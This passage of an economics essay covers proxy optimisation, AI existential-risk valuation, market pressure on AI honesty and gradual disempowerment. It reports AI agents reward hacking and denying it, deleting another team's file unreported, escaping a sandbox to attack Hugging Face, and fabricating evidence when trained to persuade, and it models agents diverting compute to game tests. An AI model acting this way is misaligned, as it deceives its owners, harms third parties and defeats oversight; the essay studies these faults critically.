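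Their example is a service that recommends content to its users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. She puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy, since well-being in particular is very hard to measure. Suppose that the service starts out with plenty of variety and well-being, and that no feature can fall below zero. The machine might then take it through these stages:

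| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The designer gains at first because the service earned so little, but she ends up worse off than when she started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If any variety were left, the machine could increase the proxy by giving up a little variety and using the freed attention to raise revenue, so it would not yet have settled. This happens even though the proxy does not penalize variety.

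That result does not show that the person loses overall, because the extra revenue might be worth it. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which pursuing *any* such proxy eventually pushes her utility below any level we care to name:

- Changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, for every level of utility, the possible states that give her at least that much must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
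- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough to do the damage.

Under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if each feature matters less, relative to the resources it uses, as the designer gets more of it. The table does not meet the second condition, because well-being stops at zero and the designer's utility never falls below 14.1. If a community could go from indifference to hatred and violence, she could lose far more.

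The model also has two remedies. The machine can safely improve the features in the proxy if it has to leave the omitted ones unchanged. The person can also keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most to her at the time, which works if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than she can respond.

A company that maximises profit is optimising a proxy that includes only things with prices, and the villagers' quiet has no price. If louder turbines are cheaper, the company will choose louder ones until extra noise saves no more money. Better optimisation can make this worse. A lazy manager may leave the stream alone because he hasn't worked out how to profit from it, but a better manager, or an AI, may find a way.

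But real economies have protections that the model's machine lacks. Many unpriced things do not compete with priced ones. The company, for example, gains nothing by spoiling the villagers' friendships. Others affect prices indirectly, as quiet does by raising the price of houses on a street. Governments can also revise the proxy by taxing a harm or making companies liable for it. Many rivers in rich countries are cleaner now than in 1960, even though the economies around them are much larger. Such revision takes time and depends on somebody noticing the damage while it can still be undone.

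### The ecological critique

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, doubt that revising prices is enough. They argue that we can hardly expect AI to serve human well-being and the environment if the economy that produces it does not. In their view, the present economy pursues endless growth. They cite estimates that humanity has crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries" (limits on pressures such as climate change and nutrient pollution) while billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs. They say markets worsen this by responding to advertising and ability to pay instead of to needs.

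They do not expect greater efficiency to solve the problem, because people tend to use more of something when it takes fewer resources to make (the *rebound effect*). If a new chip halves the electricity needed for an AI answer, and people then ask for three times as many answers, electricity use rises by 50%.

O'Neill and colleagues would replace maximising with *satisficing*, reaching an adequate level of several things at once without pushing any of them to an extreme. People would be guaranteed minimum levels of things like health and education, and resource use would be capped, perhaps including data centres' energy use. This is a sensible response to the problem of incomplete proxies, because the designer in the table lost out only when the machine kept maximising. Somebody would still have to decide which things to include and how much of each is enough.

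Their evidence on AI itself is mixed. They report that over 80 percent of studies portray AI's effects on the environment as positive, and object that most of these examine particular applications and ignore effects on the whole economy. The criticism is fair, but it leaves the overall effect unknown. They also claim that building advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. But developers train models to do things like answer questions and complete tasks, and a model does not acquire the goal of raising GDP just because its developer works in a growing economy. The argument is stronger for companies, which will use AI for whatever is profitable.

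A critic could also accept the caps and reject the rest. A limit on carbon dioxide works in a growing economy too, but growth then has to come from activities that emit less of it.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could eventually allocate resources by need instead of by price, with the public voting on the options. They think this might answer the old objection that central planning requires too much computation. But Hayek mainly objected that planners lack knowledge, not computing power. An AI could ask everyone what they value, which no planner in 1945 could have done. Still, if people gave up nothing by asking for more, they would have good reason to exaggerate.

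### Workers who lose their jobs

A translator earns $50,000 a year by translating 1,000 pages. An AI service then offers her clients the same work for $5 a page. They save $45,000, and she takes another job that pays $30,000. Her clients gain $25,000 more than she loses, so the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if they give her nothing.

Economists call her loss a *pecuniary externality* because it reaches her through prices and wages rather than directly, as noise would. Korinek describes people like her as innocent bystanders, since nobody asked for their consent. Some economists reply that such losses are mere redistribution, which the government can reverse if it wants to. Korinek answers that we can separate efficiency from distribution in this way only if we have lump-sum transfers, which he says do not exist in practice, or if we care only about total income, which hardly anyone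 does. He adds that the first welfare theorem is about using existing resources well and does not guarantee that markets will choose the right inventions.

The translator may have lost more than her income. A job can also provide companionship, structure and standing, which she cannot buy separately or fully insure against losing. Korinek finds it odd that we punish theft but celebrate entrepreneurs who take away people's livelihoods.

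The comparison with theft goes too far, because the translator never owned her clients. A right to keep them would force them to keep paying $50 a page, and would price out a refugee who can now afford to have a hospital letter translated. A new bakery also takes customers from old ones, and if the losers could always block such changes, there would be very little progress. Korinek himself thinks technological progress since the Industrial Revolution has probably been highly positive for humanity. He also points out that replacing well-paid workers such as radiologists could reduce inequality.

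He wants innovators and governments to compare the gains with the losses that remain after compensation, giving more weight to poorer people's dollars. He would also steer research towards AI that makes workers more valuable, though he admits it can be hard to tell beforehand whether an invention will help workers or replace them. Because of that difficulty, the case for compensating the translator is stronger than the case for blocking the service.

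Compensation would matter far more if machines could eventually do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive. Almost everybody could then be in the same position as the farmer in Malawi. Korinek warns that people whose only income is wages would be unable to pay for what they need to survive.

### The price of a catastrophe

The largest unpriced harm is probably the risk that advanced AI will kill a large part of humanity, or everyone. Korinek explains why developers may take too much of this risk. A researcher who builds the most powerful AI system can expect fame, power and money, but everyone is harmed if it goes wrong. She may also be overconfident, and afraid that a rival will get there first. The total risk grows with the number of teams. If 100 teams each independently take a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity, it is about 9.5 percent.

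Economists can estimate what it would be worth to avoid such a risk by using the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose that 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies use figures of about this size when they judge safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same figure to AI:

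1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

This cost of $100,000 per person is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. It can exceed a year's income because it reflects the value of all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion. A company that expected to earn $1 trillion from a system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone could go ahead even though the cost to Americans alone would be 34 times as large.

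Nobody can buy this kind of safety just for herself. A woman who spent $100,000 on safety research would reduce the risk very slightly for eight billion people and get almost none of the benefit. This is the same problem the shopper with the hen has, on a much larger scale.

Jones estimates how much a society should spend if it could act together. His rough calculation multiplies three cautious guesses:

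0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The first number means that spending 1 percent more on safety would cut the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The second is the risk itself, and the third is the value of an average American's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. This suggests spending about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk. In his fuller model, with a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and spending able to eliminate at most half of it, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. The average best level across 10 million simulations with different assumptions was 8.1 percent. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

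These numbers depend heavily on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and nobody has good evidence about that. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. The best amount would also be nothing if the risk in the main case were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. But 1 percent is low compared with many researchers' estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

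In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones asks when AI's benefits would justify the risk. In one model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year it is used. Jones made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. If utility is logarithmic, as in the example of the two bidders, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but would have a one in three chance of dying out. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with an exponent of 2 in the formula used for the British welfare weights, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not start in either case.

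AI that lengthened lives could justify a larger gamble, because extra years of life do not lose value the way a second car does. In another of Jones's models, with an exponent of 2, people should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to about 5 percent for rapid growth, but up to 29 percent if AI would also halve the death rate. When he gives the future much more weight and supposes that AI makes everyone infinitely rich, the limit is about 3 percent without longer lives and 91 percent with them. Few people would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction for any benefit. The limit is that high because the model adds up the longer lives of everyone who might ever live, and whether we should add lives up this way is a moral question.

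The 2025 estimates mostly leave out future people, which avoids this question. Counting just one future generation, as large as the present one, raises Jones's best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Neither paper assigns any value to animals. The $10 million is also an American figure. If the value of a life rose in proportion to income, the same calculation for a country with a hundredth of America's income would give $1,000 per person, even though extinction would kill its people too.

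In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people disagree. If a tenth of the population died, there would still be people to bury the dead, raise their children and rebuild.

People also differ in how much risk they would accept. In Jones's models, poor people are willing to take more risk than rich people because they have more to gain from growth. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If one of them takes a risk with AI, everyone else bears it too, including people who would not have accepted it for any amount of money.

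## What market competition rewards in AI systems

Many faults in AI products hurt the people who pay for them, and competition can do a lot to correct these faults. A landlord who pays for an AI agent to keep his accounts does not want it to invent receipts. If it does, he will cancel and warn other landlords, and the company selling it will have to fix the fault or lose business. Nobody has to convince the company that inventing receipts is wrong. This pressure is a good reason to expect reasonable honesty from AI built for profit, and unlike the market in humane eggs, it does not depend on anyone caring about strangers.

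Market competition discourages a fault in an AI system only if the customer notices it, is harmed by it and can switch to another product. An agent that overlooks a landlord's tax deduction may lose him money for years without his knowing. One that invents repair bills to lower his taxes harms other taxpayers, but he may be pleased with it. If six years of his records are in a format that no other program can read, he may put up with mistakes he sees every month. Customers also enjoy some faults, such as a chatbot's flattery.

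Professional buyers can react very fast when they can see a fault. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called GPT-6.2 Astra basically unusable eight minutes after OpenAI released it in November 2026. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and odd. Developers complained that it communicated badly and made things up more often. They also had alternatives, as Astra scored 62 on a broad index of model ability, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

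Competition can work against honesty when buyers can't tell which AI systems are honest. Suppose it costs a company $5 a month per customer to stop its AI agent from inventing receipts, and a landlord would gladly pay $20 for that if he could tell the difference. If he can't, he will buy whichever agent is $5 cheaper, and the careful company will lose his business. Better information could solve this problem without changing anyone's values.

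### A public score for cheating

AI agents sometimes cheat in ways that leave the work looking finished. In *reward hacking*, an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored to get a high score without doing the job properly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the task or its environment. The institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most would not admit it when asked. So a landlord who has an agent do his accounts may not learn much by asking it whether it did them properly.

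On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures this fault, among others. The test of reward hacking uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The differences between models were very large:

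| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This table could show a buyer that the developer's name is not a reliable guide to how often a model cheats, since the rates for Google's models range from 8 to 63 percent. Small differences mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The rates also depend on the scenarios. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a separate test of 13 models, found rates between 0 and 13.9 percent. A model that rarely cheats can still have other weaknesses. Google's newest models were among the most resistant when Gray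 Swan tested whether outsiders could hijack agents by planting instructions in the material they read.

Gray Swan wants the tracker to help businesses judge the risk of using a particular model, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to be lenient when it rates its customers. Gray Swan publishes the full data, so other people can check for leniency.

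There is no evidence yet, so soon after the launch, that buyers have acted on the scores. Even later, it may be hard to tell whether they did. Developers had criticised Astra, the model that cheated least, two weeks earlier for faults they could see. It also costs an average of $4 per task on the ability index, 85 percent less than Claude Fable 5.2 at $26.54. If Astra's sales rise, buyers may have chosen it for its honesty or for its price. The evidence would be better if customers who had seen the scores switched to a model that cheated less but had a similar price and similar abilities.

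Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as the earlier Claude Opus 5, so at least one developer seems to have reduced cheating before the tracker existed. This is consistent with the argument that sellers fix what customers dislike. But Anthropic's staff may also have disliked the cheating themselves, or reduced it because it distorts their own research by making a model look more capable than it is.

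Informing buyers also does nothing to address harm to other people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from the isolated system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. About 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. A buyer might reasonably worry that an agent will delete his own files, but he has less reason to pay extra for one that leaves other people's files alone.

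### Training AI to please an audience

Sellers can also use AI to write advertisements, which then compete for customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models directly on an audience's preferences made the models less honest. The title borrows from an essay in which Moloch, a god who demanded human sacrifices, stands for competition that makes everybody give up something they value.

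They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models had three jobs:

- writing sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions
- writing campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress
- writing social media posts about news articles

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers then said what they thought of the messages and chose one. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, played all twenty, each with a different personality.

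El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate only the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to them. In *text feedback*, it also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought. A customer might say that she liked the colours but wondered about the material, which gives the model more information than her choice alone. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each job, and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for misleading or harmful content.

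Their headline results are striking:

- In sales, a 6.3 percent increase came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing.
- In elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric.
- On social media, a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

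The models did this despite instructions to be truthful. But the gains are percentage points above an even split when a trained model competed with its original, not increases in money or votes, so "6.3 percent" means the trained model won about 56 percent of the comparisons. The sales and election figures also combine different training runs. The 6.3 percent gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misleading pitches increased by only 5.7 percent, while the 14.0 percent increase in misleading pitches came from Llama with text feedback.

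The absolute rates give a clearer picture. This table shows the percentage of messages with each fault before training, after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and after text feedback (TFB):

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
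| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harm on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, a 57 percent increase but only about five more pitches in 1,024. That version of Qwen won just 50.08 percent of its sales comparisons, so its pitches became misleading more often without selling more. Llama's social media posts are the clearest exception to the trade-off, because they became more popular with readers while disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

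El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models again won more often, and populism and misleading sales pitches again increased. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harm fell slightly. Populism is also a debatable measure of dishonesty because, as El and Zou acknowledge, it can reflect what people really feel.

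Real people also preferred the pitches written by the version of Llama trained with text feedback. They chose them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly as the simulation predicted, although nobody spent any money. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. If the case turned out to be hard plastic, a real customer could return it and leave a bad review, but a simulated customer never receives the case. El and Zou suggest that real users might therefore punish invented claims more than simulated ones do.

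The experiment is a good model of a market in which sellers compete on first impressions and buyers never find out what they bought, but a poor model of a shop that depends on returning customers. Politics and news may be closer to the first kind. In another example, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. A reader who repeats the wrong figure loses nothing and will probably never learn of the error.

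### Making honesty pay

In a later study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models on a harder form of persuasion and then tried to make them honest. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor could use only evidence from a fixed list, which made fabrications easier to catch than in an open debate.

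After each turn, the juror gave a probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the increase in this probability over the game. With a stubborn juror, who started at 10 percent, training raised the average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 37 to 86 for one with 8 billion. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In the 1804 case of Francis Smith, tried for murdering Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

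The models also made up more claims when they later played a seller showing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient, though they had trained on neither role. They got worse at recognising their own made-up claims, so some of these may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies, though both mislead customers.

Inventing evidence went with greater persuasion, but so did some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument. Training that rewards only the result has no reason to prefer one to the other. Wei and colleagues tried several ways to change this:

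- They gave the models definitions of 31 acceptable tactics and 11 unacceptable ones. This helped a little at first, but the effect faded as training went on. The models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they knew a tactic was forbidden, and they used it anyway.
- They first trained the models on honest examples, some written by the stronger model GPT-5.4-mini. This helped more, but also faded.
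- They trained the models to recognise inventions. Recognition became almost perfect, but the models used just as many unacceptable tactics as before.
- They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of unacceptable tactic used in a game. Inventing evidence then paid only if it raised the juror's probability of convicting by more than 30 percentage points.

The combination of definitions, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalties worked best. Unacceptable tactics fell by 72 percent for the smaller model and 61 percent for the larger one, while persuasion still improved by 31 and 48.5 percent. Threats and other kinds of pressure fell more than distortion did. The jurors were simulated, and the model that simulated them also labelled the prosecutor's tactics, so it may have missed some that a person would notice.

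A seller can therefore train an AI salesman to be more honest and more persuasive than it was before. But models trained with penalties gained much less persuasive power than models trained without them. A company that cared only about this month's sales would leave the penalties out. A company would have a reason to include them if customers came back more often to honest sellers, if lying carried a fine, or if its managers thought lying was wrong.

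Large models can also misbehave for profit. Wei and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 ran a simulated vending business and used unacceptable tactics on its suppliers to get better prices. Andon Labs called the model "once again the best capitalist, once again misaligned".

### Agents that waste their owners' computers

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether wages and prices can restrain AI agents that do not do what their owners want. In his model, a firm owns a fixed amount of computing capacity and an agent decides how to use it. The agent can do useful work or divert capacity to something the owner does not value, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own test score. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the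 capacity.

In this economy, useful AI work and human labour each make the other more valuable. If agents at every software firm divert more capacity away from useful work, the firms have less use for human engineers and try to hire fewer. Because the number of engineers is fixed, their wages fall until all of them have jobs again. Cheaper engineers make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit has more reason to return capacity to it. The fall in wages therefore limits the damage without anyone detecting or punishing the agent, although the engineers bear some of the loss.

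The opposing force is risk. Pinter assumes that diversion makes a common disaster more likely, such as an attack by rogue agents that spreads through systems many firms share. A disaster destroys part of every firm's income but leaves the agents' test scores alone. When agents expect a disaster, useful work seems less worthwhile to them and the test score relatively better, so they divert more. An agent stops diverting when the two sides of this equation are equal:

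share of income kept × profit from one more unit of useful work = extra score from one more unit diverted

The "share of income kept" is what firms expect to have left after allowing for the risk of disaster. Pinter illustrates the model with numbers under which a disaster destroys 99 percent of output, and finds three levels of diversion at which the equation holds. Working through his formulas gives the rest of this table, in which the most that the economy could produce is 1:

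| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of income kept | Profit from one more useful unit | Expected profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 1.02 | 0.02 |

The fourth column shows how strongly wages and scarcity encourage useful work. When agents divert 87 percent of capacity, wages are a third lower than in the first row and another unit of useful work is five times as profitable. But firms expect to keep only 2 percent of that profit, so the agents still prefer raising the test score to doing useful work.

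The first and last rows are both stable, so the same economy can settle into a good equilibrium or a bad one. Useful work is worth doing if every agent expects the others to behave, because profits then look safe, but if they all expect diversion, it isn't worth doing and they divert too. The middle row is unstable because a small error in what the agents expect would grow until they ended up in one of the other two. If the agents cared roughly a fifth more about their test scores, only the bad equilibrium would remain. If they cared much less, they would divert nothing, so an agent can have somewhat wrong goals and still do its job.

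In this model, firms can buy too much AI. A firm that buys more computing capacity considers its own profit and knows its agent will waste some of the capacity. But it ignores that its purchase helps push up wages, which makes useful work less attractive to agents at every firm, and that the extra diversion of capacity raises the risk of disaster for everyone. Under certain conditions, people would be better off if all firms bought slightly less.

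With two industries, firms can also buy too little AI. Suppose that consumers need both software and devices to run it on. If the device industry buys more AI, diversion there rises, but so does the output of devices. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which gives agents at software firms a stronger reason to do useful work. In one of Pinter's examples, diversion falls by more in software than it rises in devices, so people would benefit if the device industry bought more AI. He finds that a small charge on AI capacity would help in one industry and do harm in the other, which is a problem for a government that does not know which industry is which.

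Closer checking also has mixed effects. If every firm spends more on verifying what its agents do, useful work increases and wages rise, but the higher wages weaken the agents' reason to do useful work. Pinter finds that shifting some spending from capacity to checks can make people better off, whereas only adding spending on checks may not.

To see which outcome is more likely, Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values to put into the one-industry version. Their central estimates produced a single equilibrium in which there was fairly little diversion and shared risk added little, though their adverse scenarios produced much larger losses. Pinter presents this as an exploratory exercise. It is very weak evidence about the real economy, because language models have no special access to how much agents care about test scores, and they were estimating the faults of systems like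 themselves.

The model's main contribution is to show that market discipline can fail even when AI agents care about profit, because their behaviour also depends on what they expect of one another. In the basic version, an owner cannot replace a wasteful agent with a better one. Replacement could be a stronger form of discipline, and a tracker of cheating rates might help the owner do it. The basic version also treats agents as independent, although many firms rent theirs from the same few developers. When Pinter lets one AI system control the agents at many firms, diversion can go up or down, because the system would take into account the shared risk but also that diversion lowers the wages its firms pay.

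### Output that nobody checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think that checking will become the main limit on what AI is worth. The cost of getting a machine to do a task is falling fast as computing improves, but the cost of verifying that it did the task properly falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, they expect AI to produce more and more work that is too expensive to check.

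A hypothetical city pays engineers $1,000 per report for 500 bridge inspection reports a year. An AI company offers 5,000 reports at $200 each, and the city accepts. Its spending rises from $500,000 to $1 million, so measured production doubles. But the city still has only enough staff to check 500 reports. The other 4,500 look just as professional, but if they miss most of the cracks, the city has paid for reports that are of little use. Catalini and colleagues call such output "counterfeit utility". They warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows rapidly while the benefit to people shrinks.

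Competition makes this worse if buyers cannot tell good reports from bad ones. A company that has an engineer check every report might have to charge $600, and would lose the contract to the one charging $200. Catalini and colleagues argue that using unverified AI becomes rational for each firm, because the firm keeps the savings while much of the risk falls on others. In this example, those others include drivers who cross the bridge and may have had no say in the contract.

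They also point out that the first widely used AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose output people can check in seconds. If so, much of the evidence that customers keep AI companies honest comes from the products that are easiest to check, and it may be a poor guide to agents that work alone for a week.

Unchecked work can still be good. If the AI's reports are as good as the engineers', the city gets ten times as many for twice the money. The city also doesn't need to check every report to estimate how many are wrong. If about a tenth are, checking 250 chosen at random would show the error rate to within roughly four percentage points. People already buy many things they cannot judge, such as surgery and car repairs, and rely on licences, guarantees and reputation. The argument against relying on unchecked work is most convincing for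 faults that are too rare for a sample to catch and too serious to discover by experience, such as a missed crack that brings down a bridge.

Using a second AI to check the first would make verification cheap too, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots, so that the checker approves mistakes it should catch. The risk is greater if both come from the same developer or learned from the same data. A checker that works differently, such as a sensor that measures how far the bridge bends under a lorry, would provide more independent evidence.

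The number of people able to check AI's work may also shrink. Engineers learn to spot a bad report partly by writing reports when they are young, and a city that buys its reports from an AI company no longer needs young engineers to write them. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where people mainly used AI to replace work, while employment held steady or grew where they used it to assist workers.

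## Whether markets still follow human wants when AI does most of the work

A young engineer whom the city no longer hires misses out on a salary as well as training. She would have spent that salary on things like coffee and rent, giving other people a reason to roast beans or look after a building. The claim that markets track human wants relies on people earning money by making things for one another and steering production by spending it. If AI did nearly all the work, this loop would break unless people got money some other way.

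In the United States, people do most of the producing and most of the buying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer spending at about 70 percent of GDP and pay for labour at about 60 percent, and describes labour's share as stable for over a century.

Newer figures for labour's share are lower. Workers received 52.8 percent of the output of American nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of all US income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 with a share below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). These measures cover different things from the 60 percent figure, so the gap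 is not a sudden ten-point fall, but both are very low compared with their own past levels.

AI has probably caused little of the fall in labour's share so far. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites an official series in which that share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, before chatbots were useful. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, see no big effects of AI on employment yet. Workers' pay can also rise while their share falls. If output doubles from 100 to 200 and workers' share falls from 60 to 50 percent, their pay rises from 60 to 100.

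Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, slightly faster than the economy as a whole at 3.4 percent. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. Home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3 percent, which Rainey attributes to data centres crowding it out.

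### Growing richer and counting for less

Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that today's markets are ethical or just, only that they broadly give people what they want. They argue that this could stop, roughly as follows:

1. Two things keep an economy serving people. People push it deliberately, for example by striking or boycotting a company, and it also needs their work, so it cannot neglect them for long.
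2. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to others. A calculator does the sums, but somebody has to know which sums to do. AI may become better at both.
3. Firms that keep people on will lose to firms that don't. A company can copy an AI worker, run it all night and pay no social security contributions for it.
4. As wages shrink, so does household spending, unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale.
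5. AI systems also take over decisions about what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest.
6. Production follows human wants less and less. The companies that gain use their money to influence politics and culture, which might otherwise have stopped the process.

Firms may not hold back at the third step, even though the workers they replace are also customers, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why. Suppose a worker spends $40,000 a year, divided equally among ten firms. If one of these firms replaces him, it loses $4,000 in sales and saves his whole salary, while the other nine lose $36,000 in sales between them.

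Rising wages would not show that people were safe, either. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like theirs assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This is a fair objection to the fourth and fifth steps, since millions of people who had lost their wages could still vote and probably would.

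People could lose influence even while getting richer. Suppose total spending grows from 100 to 1,000, and human spending grows from 100 to 200. People can buy twice as much, but they now direct only a fifth of total spending, and AI systems direct the rest. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. The economy could appear to be booming while most of its activity went into computing for purposes that matter to no human.

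In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This can happen when people's share of total spending falls and something they need is in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose that people and AI systems each spend a tenth of their money on renting land. At the start, people have all the money, 100, so they spend 10 and get all the land. Later, people have 200 and AI systems have 800, so people spend 20, AI systems spend 80, and people get a fifth of the land. Even if people spent all 200 on land, they would get only 71 percent of it (200/280) and have nothing left for anything else. Food could become expensive because it needs land, though films and conversation probably wouldn't.

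In this example, people rent. If they owned the land, the AI systems would have to pay them for it, and the rising price would make them rich.

### Davidson on who gets the income

The researcher Tom Davidson makes ownership the centre of his reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but the income from production would still have to go to somebody. He considers three possibilities:

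- AI systems earn no wages. All income then comes from capital, and humans own the capital.
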